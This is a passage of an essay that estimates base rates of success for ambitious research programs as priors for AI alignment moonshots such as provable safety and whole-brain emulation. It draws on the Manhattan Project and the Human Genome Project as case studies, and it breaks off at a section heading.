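# Base rates of success for ambitious research programs as priors for alignment moonshots

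## Base rates, moonshots and what counts as success

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Much alignment research gradually improves current methods of training and testing. Some researchers want to try alignment moonshots, which are far more ambitious programs that will probably fail but would solve much of the problem if they worked. One example is provable safety, which aims for a mathematical proof, relative to a model of the world, that an AI system will stay within stated safety limits. Another is whole-brain emulation, which aims for a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

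Suppose a funder asks three advisers how likely a proposal for one of these programs is to work, and they answer 1%, 10% and 40%. Those differences greatly affect how the proposal compares with a safer one. *Hits-Based Giving*, an account by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving of its method, compares two grants of $1 million. The safe grant will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the risky one has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the funder rates them as equally promising. If the risky grant's chance of success were 1%, its expected value would fall to 50 deaths prevented, and at 40% it would rise to 2,000. Coefficient Giving also suspects that its own models and intuitions err toward optimism more often than pessimism, which is a good reason to want an estimate that doesn't come from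 the proposal itself.

### Starting from past cases

An obvious source for that number is the record of similar efforts. The past cases a forecaster compares with a new one are its reference class, and the share of those cases that had a given outcome is the base rate. The base rate is a natural candidate for the forecaster's prior, which is the probability they give that outcome before weighing the details of the new case.

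Suppose the funder finds 20 past programs about as ambitious as the one proposed, and 3 of them reached their goals. The funder's starting estimate is then the base rate of 3 in 20, or 15%. The new team already has a working prototype, as did 2 of the 3 successes and 4 of the 17 failures when they launched. Two of the six programs with prototypes therefore succeeded, which raises the estimate to about 33%. With so few programs, the estimate depends heavily on how people score the doubtful cases. If the funder had scored just one of the four failures that had a prototype as a success, the base rate would be 20% and the final estimate 50%.

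*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) traces the theory behind this method to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to underestimate the cost, duration and risk of what they plan and to overestimate the benefits. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to take an "outside view", which bases the forecast on the results of comparable ventures instead of the project's own plan (the "inside view"). In an example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), members of a team writing a curriculum first made a forecast from what they knew of their own work. A second forecast, based on how similar teams had fared, came only after someone put a question to the team's curriculum expert. Statistically, the outside view moves the best guess toward the average of the class and widens the range of outcomes to match the class's actual results.

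Engineers and planners developed the method on roads and railways, where comparable projects are plentiful. Even there, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding the right reference class "involves both art and science", and the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Someone could therefore argue that alignment is too different from past projects for the method to apply. But in Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier says the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is people on a project starting to call it unique. His evidence concerns capital investment projects, and a proof that a superhuman AI is safe may have few close comparisons, but it would still be odd to ignore the more distant ones.

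### What the two moonshots would deliver

Provable safety, which its supporters also call guaranteed safe AI, would provide a quantitative guarantee instead of a report that testers found no serious problem. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe this guarantee as a proof that a system meets a written safety specification, or at least a sound upper limit on the probability that it won't. They object that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case,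 arguing that a system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes. Proofs are also easy to check, so people could rely on one even if they didn't trust the AI that wrote it.

Outsiders could also read and dispute a written specification, and rival states could confirm each other's compliance without much trust, as they do under some nuclear treaties. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once the methods existed, each new system would cost much less to verify, so developers would have less reason to skimp on verification. The weak point is the model of the world, because a proof based on a wrong model doesn't show that the system is safe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs that the model is inaccurate while the system runs, and handing control to a backup if any appear.

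Whole-brain emulation would deliver a running copy of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation reproduces the causes inside the brain as well as the output, so it would either have the memory or report that it was missing. Neuroscientists want emulations for basic insight, and clinicians want them as a fast way to test treatments.

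The alignment argument for emulation is that a copied human would already have human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Rao's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) reports that the Oxford researcher Maria Avramidou argued at the following year's workshop that nobody would need to specify an emulation's initial values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises further reasons that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014: people have long experience of reasoning about other people, and emulation is easier to see coming because it needs enormous investment in scanning hardware. *Digital people could make AI safer* adds that emulated people would be cheap to consult, so AI developers could use far more human oversight.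 Salamon's early talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued that emulations could provide more time for safety work. If the leading project is four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, the emulations have four thousand years of their own time in which to design safe AI.

The case for emulation is easy to attack, since human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power, and ordinary people may struggle to follow minds that run much faster than theirs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* concedes both points and replies that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. The more serious problem is timing. Salamon was least sure that emulation could come first, since the hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience it requires would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole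 brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't reach a full emulation without producing partial ones, which would put dangerous capabilities in the hands of AI developers. Emulation comes close to the definition of a moonshot, since one workshop cited in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* judged it potentially the most impactful of the neuroscience approaches to AI safety and also the least feasible.

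### Four questions for scoring a program

The success rate of ambitious programs can depend heavily on how success is defined. In Budzier's data on more than 22,000 projects, about 50% came in on or under budget, but only 8% met both budget and schedule. The Project Management Institute reports that just 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The definition can also change whether a single project counts as a success. The Sydney Opera House was finished very late and far over budget, but it is now one of the world's best-known buildings. A German supermarket company paid €500 million for new accounting software, which launched on schedule and won industry prizes. Fifteen months later, a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't suit the business.

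Four questions capture most of what people mean when they call a research program a success:

1. Did the program reach its stated goal, meaning what its leaders said at launch that it would achieve, before any revision?
2. Did it do so by the stated date and within the stated budget?
3. Did the result that people funded it for follow, such as cures, electricity or victory in a war?
4. How much of it would have happened without the program?

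Suppose that in 2000 a government launches a ten-year, $1 billion program to develop a membrane that halves the energy needed to turn seawater into fresh water. It wants cheap water for its dry cities. The researchers reach the stated goal in 2014, four years late and 60% over budget. The price of water barely moves, because pipes and plants turn out to cost more than energy. In 2015 a foreign company unveils a nearly identical membrane, developed independently with its own money, which suggests that the program brought the technology forward by about a year. People could truthfully call this program either a success or a waste.

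In another version of the story, the best membrane saves only 20% by 2008, and the managers rewrite the goal as "demonstrate a 20% saving at pilot scale". In 2010 they announce that they have met it on time and on budget. The program counts as a complete success under the revised goal, even though it failed to meet the goal set in 2000.

Programs often revise their goals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this rebaselining. GAO's *Information Technology* estimates that about 48% of the 778 major computing projects planned for fiscal year 2008 had been rebaselined, based on a survey of the managers of 180 projects chosen at random. Some had sound reasons, such as a change in funding, but agencies can also use a new baseline to hide overruns and delays. An earlier GAO review of weapons programs (2005) warned that comparing a program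 only with its latest baseline may hide how it has performed over time.

Medical trials give some idea of how large the effect can be. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials from before 2000 had been registered in advance, and the researchers had more freedom to measure many things and report the best result. Of these trials, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 trials from 2000 on were all registered before publication, and the researchers had to declare the main outcome in advance. Only 2 (8%) showed a benefit on that outcome. Yet 12 of the 25 had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half of the teams could have reported a success if they had been free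 to choose the main outcome afterward. Because this wasn't a controlled experiment, a thinner supply of good new drugs may explain part of the drop. Tougher comparison treatments probably don't, since the share of trials that used a placebo stayed at roughly 60%.

A moonshot's stated goal is therefore a better test of success than its spin-off benefits. Almost any large program produces something useful, so a base rate for that would be near 100% and no use to the funder. The 1%, 10% and 40% in the funder's problem are the odds of a safety guarantee or a working emulation, because those outcomes justify the risk. Spin-offs from these programs could even do harm, if the critics of partial brain emulations are right. Dalrymple and colleagues fairly point out that provably secure software or remote off-switches may be feasible even if their most ambitious plans are not, and would be worth having.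 But a funder who wants those can pay for them as modest projects, which have their own, much better odds.

Judging programs by their stated goals favors those that promise little, and it only works if the goals are defined. This causes some difficulty for brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation. Reaching the goal also doesn't guarantee the payoff. A team could complete a flawless proof about a poor model of the world and leave everyone as exposed as before, so the other three questions are still needed.

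### The nine cases

Four of the nine cases are programs that people bring up whenever someone proposes a crash effort: the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs), the Human Genome Project, fusion energy, and the War on Cancer, paired here with the BRAIN Initiative, a US program to develop tools for studying the brain. The portfolio of DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows how a funder fares when it routinely makes risky bets. The other four cases are closer to alignment in subject. They are a pair of national AI programs from the 1980s, formal verification (computer-checked proof that a program or design meets a precise specification), brain simulation and mapping, and the large programs that alignment researchers have already tried.

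Some of these are single projects with a launch date and a budget, while others are whole fields, so they don't give nine clear yes-or-no results. They are also famous cases rather than a random sample. Histories are more likely to cover the program that built the atomic bomb than one that lost its funding in its third year. A success rate calculated from these cases will probably be too high because of survivorship bias.

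## The Manhattan Project

Before funders can use the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War, as evidence about moonshots, they need to know how likely success looked at the start and how many similar programs failed. People often treat the project as proof that enough money and talent can solve almost any technical problem. In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes setting up an alert for news stories that mentioned it and finding, more or less every day, someone calling for a similar effort on renewable energy, autism, cancer or something else.

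### The physics came first

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron splits and releases energy. The split also frees neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. By April 1939 a team in Paris had measured enough of these neutrons to show that a chain reaction was possible.

A bomb would need a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and early estimates of it varied wildly. Toby Ord (2022) describes two in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of 44 tons for uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two would be enough. They were the first to calculate the critical mass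 for fast neutrons in fairly pure uranium-235. A bomb needs fast neutrons because, with slow ones, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted.

The American government was slow to act. It first funded uranium research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a US Department of Energy history. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." The turning point came in July 1941, when Britain's MAUD Committee reported that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. Even then, the head of the American program filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British program, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. An American review that November agreed with the main conclusion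 but could only narrow the critical mass to between 2 and 100 kilograms. President Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Several routes at once

Nobody yet knew how to produce fissile material in quantity. Uranium-235 is hard to separate from the common uranium-238 because the two are chemically identical and their masses differ by less than 2%. Gosling reports that a single separator of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to produce one gram. Plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the uranium. But in early 1942 no one had built a working reactor.

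In May 1942 the program's scientific leaders compared four methods of producing material for a bomb. Three would separate uranium-235, using porous barriers, centrifuges or magnets, and the fourth would make plutonium. They couldn't tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the program's leaders dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to take the other three straight to full scale without the usual pilot plants. On December 1 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium production facilities. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

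This approach saved time but wasted a lot of work. In an extract in Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success* (2025), Groves recalls that he and the physicist Arthur Compton chose helium to cool the reactors, then replaced it with water within three months. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account released in August 1945, the government admitted that a large share of two years' plutonium research would probably never serve its original purpose. Most of the money went on construction and industrial production. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein attributes about 80% of the cost to the sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

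Los Alamos still had to solve one of the hardest problems, which was how to build a plutonium bomb. The simplest bomb fires one piece of material into another down a gun barrel. This suited uranium-235, but plutonium from a reactor contains traces of plutonium-240, which can start the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together and make the bomb fizzle. Removing the plutonium-240 was impractical, so in 1944 the laboratory switched the plutonium bomb to implosion, a method it had already been considering. In implosion, shaped explosives around a ball of plutonium crush it inward much faster than a gun could join two pieces.

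Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that if the program's leaders had foreseen the problem earlier, they might have given up on plutonium. The United States tested the implosion bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. It dropped a uranium bomb of an untested design on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

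### Odds and costs at the time

In October 1942 Groves asked the leading scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material each bomb would need. He expected the answer to be within 25% or 50%. They said it was within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, he compares himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests. He couldn't sensibly decide how large the plants should be, but he went ahead with them.

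A couple of months later, Groves asked whether the leading method of producing plutonium would work. One expert was 99% confident and another gave it a 1% chance, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of Groves's memoir. A funder who averaged these estimates to 50% would miss that people who knew the subject well disagreed almost completely. The method did work, but we can't tell from a single success which expert had judged the evidence better.

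DuPont's managers thought plutonium production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. They pointed out that nylon, which was simple by comparison, had taken them many years to mass-produce, as Groves recalls in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). Some of the Chicago scientists were far more optimistic and told Groves they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. The construction workforce peaked at 45,000.

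The cost estimates were also far too low. The MAUD Committee had expected a plant capable of making ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, estimated that the whole effort would cost $400 million. It cost about $2 billion, five times as much (Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a Congressional Research Service study, gives an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project cost about 15 times that.

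### Was it a good bet?

Wellerstein argues that the project was unlikely to succeed in 1942 and 1943, when serious spending began, and that the work then proved much harder than its planners had expected. Because the bombs worked, the project now seems inevitable, and even like a good gamble. Wellerstein thinks it could never have survived outside scrutiny. Bush asked Roosevelt to keep the funding request away from the usual congressional committee. He cited secrecy, but Wellerstein reports that he also feared no such committee would accept that the bomb was a worthwhile gamble and not science fiction.

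Theory had already shown a bomb to be possible before the government spent most of the money. It spent only about $15 million before September 1942 and roughly $1.8 billion over the next three years, so more than 99% of the spending came after the MAUD report. Planners were still unsure how much material they needed and which method would produce it, but they could deal with both problems by building large plants and trying several methods. Two very different bombs were ready within days of each other. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance of both working would have been only 1%. They weren't independent, since they shared managers, scientists and an enormous budget, but the double success is still evidence against very low odds.

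Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different outcomes. By 1942 there was a strong case that someone would eventually build a bomb. Building one before the war ended was much less certain, and theory was little help in predicting it. Fusion research shows that decades of engineering can remain even when the physics is sound. Japan announced its surrender 30 days after the New Mexico test, so a short delay would have made the bomb too late for the war.

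In September 1944, the first big reactor at Hanford, Washington, shut down because a "poisoning" process halted the chain reaction. Engineers revived it by filling 504 spare fuel tubes, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Some people had wanted a smaller reactor without the spares.

The stage of the research therefore matters a great deal when a funder compares a new moonshot with the Manhattan Project. In 1939 even Fermi was skeptical, and published and private estimates of the critical mass would soon differ by a factor of tens of thousands. By late 1941 two national committees had agreed that a bomb was feasible. Comparing an alignment proposal with the project as it stood in 1942 implies that the proposal's basic theory is already in place.

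### The other wartime programs

All five major powers that Ord compares had atomic programs during the war, so the American success is only part of the record. He treats the five programs as something of a natural experiment.

Germany started a secret project early, in April 1939, though it had driven out many of its best physicists. Those who remained mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and dismissed it as a reactor material. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Even so, by April 1942 they had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But they didn't press for a much larger program, and the government gave the work a lower priority. They came close to a self-sustaining reaction in early 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Germany had the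 industrial capacity to do more, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

Britain led on theory but lacked the resources to build the plants while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the American project. Ord thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb during the war without them. The Soviet Union cut back its program after the German invasion of 1941 and had only about 20 scientists on it in 1943. These scientists were short of uranium and, until spies corrected them, wrongly believed that a reactor needed enriched fuel. Japan had about 100 researchers and built several cyclotrons, machines for studying nuclei, but it lacked uranium, and other needs took priority as wartime shortages worsened.

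One success in five gives a base rate of 20%, or 25% if Britain and the United States count as a single program. Counting France as a sixth attempt lowers the 20% rate to about 17%, since France did important early research before the German occupation ended it in June 1940. But only the United States paid for industrial-scale production, so the rate among fully funded programs is one in one.

That last figure is the least useful to a funder. Governments decide whether to pay for the final stage partly by how promising the early work looks, so a count of fully funded programs leaves out many of the failures. But the four other programs ran out of time, materials or political support, and none showed that a bomb was impossible. The 20% is better read as the chance that a wartime program would have enough of all three, and even that estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five attempts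 at the same device.

### Apollo and energy research

Apollo, the American program to land people on the Moon, is the other famous success of this kind. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and astronauts landed in July 1969. Stine compares both programs with federal energy technology research, which grew rapidly after the 1973 oil crisis and which most people consider less successful.

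| | Manhattan Project (1942–46) | Apollo (1960–73) | Energy research (1974–2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average cost per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo took a much larger share of the economy than energy research did, but funding doesn't fully explain why they succeeded. Between 1975 and 1980 energy research received an average of $7 billion a year, as much as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project. Stine emphasizes two other differences. The bomb and Moon programs each had a single, concrete goal, while energy researchers were supposed to diversify supplies, protect the environment and produce something commercially viable, and these aims sometimes conflicted.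 The government was also the customer for bombs and Moon rockets, whereas new energy technology had to attract private buyers, who could lose interest when oil became cheap. Three programs are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most, especially since policymakers had picked out the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded.

### Scoring the project

The Manhattan Project reached its stated goal of building an atomic bomb. The New Mexico test proved this immediately, but alignment has no comparably decisive test.

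The project's record on time and cost is mixed. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945, and the test came 16 days after that period ended. His earlier suggestion, in March 1942, that a bomb might be ready in 1944 was less accurate. The project cost more than any of the original estimates.

It is harder to judge whether the project achieved what people wanted from it. Many of the scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Germany never came close, and Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known this. The leaders turned to Japan, which announced its surrender six days after the Nagasaki bombing. But the Soviet Union had also just entered the war against Japan, and Wellerstein thinks there are good reasons to believe the war would have ended fairly soon anyway. The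 terms and the number of further deaths might have been very different.

Without the Manhattan Project, the first atomic bomb would probably have come at least four years later. No other country was close to building one in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and historians often estimate that spying on the Western programs saved it one or two years. The Soviet government also expanded its program right after Hiroshima, when it knew for certain that a bomb would work.

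## The Human Genome Project

From 1990 to 2003, the Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. It started from a stronger position than the atomic bomb program, whose leaders committed to plutonium before anyone had built a working reactor. Chemists could already read DNA in 1990. According to *Human Genome Research*, existing methods could have achieved the project's aims, but the cost and time would have been unacceptable. The project was mostly a bet that sequencing would get much cheaper.

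### The promise and the plan

DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. The bases come in pairs, and a human genome has about 3 billion pairs. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), were in charge of the Human Genome Project. Their plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), was to determine the complete sequence and locate every gene. They expected to spend about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in total.

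Laboratories had so far sequenced just over 5 million base pairs of human DNA, less than 0.2% of the total. Each finished pair cost $2 to $5, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. The agencies aimed for 50 cents, which would bring the total down to $1.5 billion. They wouldn't consider sequencing even one whole chromosome until the cost had fallen that far. They admitted that improving the existing methods might not be enough, so they also paid for research on entirely new ones.

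No machine could read a chromosome from end to end, so researchers cut the DNA into large pieces, copied the pieces in bacteria and worked out where each one belonged. They then broke each piece into short fragments and read these by the Sanger method, in which an enzyme copies a fragment many times and a few altered bases in the mixture stop the copying at random points. This produces copies of every length, each with a dye that identifies its last base. A machine sorts the copies by length and reads the colors in order. Software then joined fragments whose ends overlapped, a step that *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares to a jigsaw puzzle.

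The agencies set numerical targets in five-year plans published in 1990, 1993 and 1998. *The Human Genome Project*, a 2003 review by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's leaders, lists the final targets and results, some of which are below. The two maps gave researchers landmarks along the chromosomes.

| | Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600–1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
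| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
| Yearly capacity | 500 million bases | Over 1,400 million bases | November 2002 |
| Cost per finished base | 25 cents at most | Under 9 cents | November 2002 |
| Share of gene-containing DNA finished | 95% | 98% | April 2003 |
| Accuracy of that sequence | 99.99% | 99.99% | April 2003 |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* gives 99% instead of 98% for the finished share.

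The table makes progress look smoother than it was. In October 1993, Collins and Galas reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that laboratories might reach 50 cents a base by 1996 but were still too slow to sequence the whole genome. The budget that year was $171 million, against an estimated need of $219 million. Collins and Galas also dropped a target of training 600 scientists a year because it had proved unattainable. In 1998 the large centers were still paying about 50 cents a base.

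### A century of work in 15 years

When scientists proposed the project in the mid-1980s, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that it would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, a sympathetic history in Issues in Science and Technology, judges that this would have been about right if the technology of 1985 had never improved. Collins and colleagues write that even the best-equipped laboratories of the time could produce only about 1,000 base pairs a day. By a rough calculation, one such laboratory would have needed about 8,200 years to sequence the genome and 80 would have needed about a century, which supports that judgment.

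Now suppose that throughput, the amount of DNA sequenced per year, doubles every 3.4 years. Over the first 3.4 years it averages about 1.44 times its starting level, so the laboratories complete 4.9 years' worth of work at the old speed. Their output doubles in each of the next three 3.4-year periods, to 9.8, 19.6 and then 39.2 years' worth. After 13.6 years they have done about 74 years' worth in total. Now working more than 16 times as fast as at the start, they finish the remaining 26 years' worth in the next 1.4 years.

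In general, if throughput doubles every *d* years, the work done after *t* years, measured in years at the original speed, is

(*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1).

With *d* = 3.4 and *t* = 15, this comes to just under 100. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The same work would have taken about 10 years if throughput had doubled every 2 years, and about 30 if it had doubled every 10.

Most of the work also comes at the end. On the 3.4-year assumption, the laboratories do only 18% of the work in the first half of the 15 years, and half of it in the last three years or so. A funder who extrapolated linearly from the midpoint would expect the project to take more than 40 years. The real project started even more slowly. In February 1999, more than eight years after the first five-year plan took effect, the centers had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. Eleven months later, 20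 centers were together sequencing 1,000 base pairs a second.

This arithmetic assumes that the doubling continues, so it doesn't justify optimism about every slow project. The agencies had some evidence that it might continue. Automatic sequencing machines had become readily available in the two years before the 1990 plan, and one person with one machine could sequence about 2,000 base pairs a day. Supporters of brain mapping hope for a similar fall in costs.

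### What the critics got wrong

Many biologists opposed the project. In 1986 the geneticist David Botstein warned a national meeting against "mindless big science", and many there agreed. He and David Baltimore, another early critic, soon came to support the project. In 1990 the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner urged researchers across the country to protest against the project, which he called a waste of national resources. The microbiologist Bernard Davis told a Senate hearing that an organized project was unnecessary because individual researchers would sequence the genome in the course of their usual work. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg argued that the sequence would reveal little for the money because so little of the genome codes for proteins.

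The technical objection failed because the technology changed. Weinberg's argument is also weaker now, since biologists have learned that parts of the genome outside the genes have important functions, as The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* describes. The complaint that the project would take money from smaller grants is harder to settle, because nobody can tell which small studies would otherwise have been funded. The project took 1.25% of NIH's budget in 1998, so any harm was probably limited. Davis may have been right that the genome would eventually have been sequenced without a central program, but it would almost certainly have happened later.

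### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome within three years and more cheaply than the public project, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera planned to keep the results in commercial databases. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, the company would use new machines that could run around the clock and skip the slow step of mapping large pieces first. Instead, it would break the whole genome into fragments at once and have a computer put them in order.

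Four months later the public project's leaders moved their completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a "working draft" by 2001. In February 1999 they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. This was a gamble, because attempts to raise a center's output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and the new date required a tenfold increase within months. The new machines also performed poorly at first. But the centers succeeded, and the two teams announced their drafts together in June 2000.

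People still dispute how much of this speed was due to Celera. *Notes from a Revolution* concludes that the project would probably have finished later without the company. In Goodman's October 1998 article *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, Francis Collins, who led the NIH part of the project, conceded that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but insisted that the public centers would have gone ahead anyway. Richard Gibbs, who worked at one of those centers, pointed out that the centers were already two years ahead of schedule. CBS News reported that public-project scientists later argued that Celera had in effect used their published data as a road map for assembling its own sequence.

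The best evidence for Celera's influence is that the public project's leaders moved the target date for the draft about 18 months earlier, less than a year after the company appeared. The evidence that Celera affected the 2003 finish is weaker. Some center directors had been calling for a much faster program since the mid-1990s. Both teams also relied on new sequencing machines, which would have sped up the work even without a race.

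### What made progress measurable

The project's managers could take such a gamble partly because they knew exactly how much work remained. The goal was to sequence a set number of bases, and they received weekly counts of what each center had finished. They could divide the genome among 20 centers in six countries and reassign a region if its center fell behind.

Researchers could also check the work piece by piece. In one exercise, two other centers checked randomly chosen files from each center. Coordinators tracked about 27,000 joins between neighboring pieces and required a justification for each. An error in one piece usually left the rest usable, so even a partly finished genome was valuable to people looking for disease genes.

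These conditions, together with a tool that was already improving, made the project unusually easy to forecast. A funder can't assume that a proof of AI safety would divide up the same way, because one false assumption about the world could make the entire proof useless.

### How complete was "complete"?

In April 2003 the project announced an essentially complete sequence. The sequence covered 92% of the genome and had fewer than 400 gaps, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from NHGRI, the NIH institute that led the work. The 2000 draft had covered 90%, with more than 150,000 gaps. Most of the missing 8% was highly repetitive DNA, in which so many fragments look alike that researchers couldn't tell where each one belonged. A separate group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, finished the sequence in March 2022.

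In 1998, some advisers to the Human Genome Project worried that without a clear definition of "finished", the project could simply declare success at its 2003 deadline. The plan therefore defined the complete sequence as the DNA that scientists could stably copy and sequence with current technology. This was an easier goal than the one set in 1990, but the project's leaders published it five years before the deadline, which makes it much more credible than a definition chosen after the results were in.

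### The medical promises

NIH and DOE told Congress in 1990 that the project would help doctors understand and "eventually treat" many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases, along with common diseases with several causes. The agencies gave no date. At the White House in June 2000, President Clinton said genome science would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

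Ten years later, Collins wrote in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest" and that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Research had changed far more. By 1989, several laboratories had spent years and about $50 million to find the gene for cystic fibrosis. Collins thought that by 2010 a good graduate student could find it in a few days.

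Collins's own forecasts missed in opposite directions. Around 2000, he predicted that sequencing a person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. The biotechnology magazine GEN notes that the company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. He also expected that by 2020 doctors would check how patients' genes affected their response to a drug before prescribing it. When GEN reviewed his predictions about 20 years later, such testing was still fairly rare.

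*The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025), a history focused on England, explains much of the disappointment. Researchers had expected a fairly small number of common genetic variants to account for much of the inherited risk of illnesses such as heart disease. In 2007 a large British study of seven common diseases found 24 places in the genome that were strongly linked, statistically, to at least one of them. But each raised the risk only slightly, and even in combination they were little use for predicting who would fall ill. A later study found no evidence of rarer variants with large effects in the traits it examined.

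Hopes then shifted to cancer and rare diseases, where there has been more success. In one study of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders, about 40% received a genetic diagnosis. Some cancer drugs aimed at particular mutations work very well. Sturdy concludes that the benefits to patients have generally been expensive, and either modest or limited to fairly small groups.

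Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017), in *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, are harsher. They plotted life expectancy and cancer deaths in the United States, Australia, Germany and Finland, and found that existing trends continued after the project ended. National averages are a crude test because they could easily hide large benefits to people with rare diseases. New drugs also take many years to develop. Still, the graphs are strong evidence against a rapid revolution in the treatment of most diseases.

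A funder in 1990 should have assigned a much lower probability to a medical revolution within 20 years than to sequencing the genome. Falling costs made sequencing achievable, but they couldn't change how many genes influence heart disease or how long it takes to test a drug.

### Scoring the project

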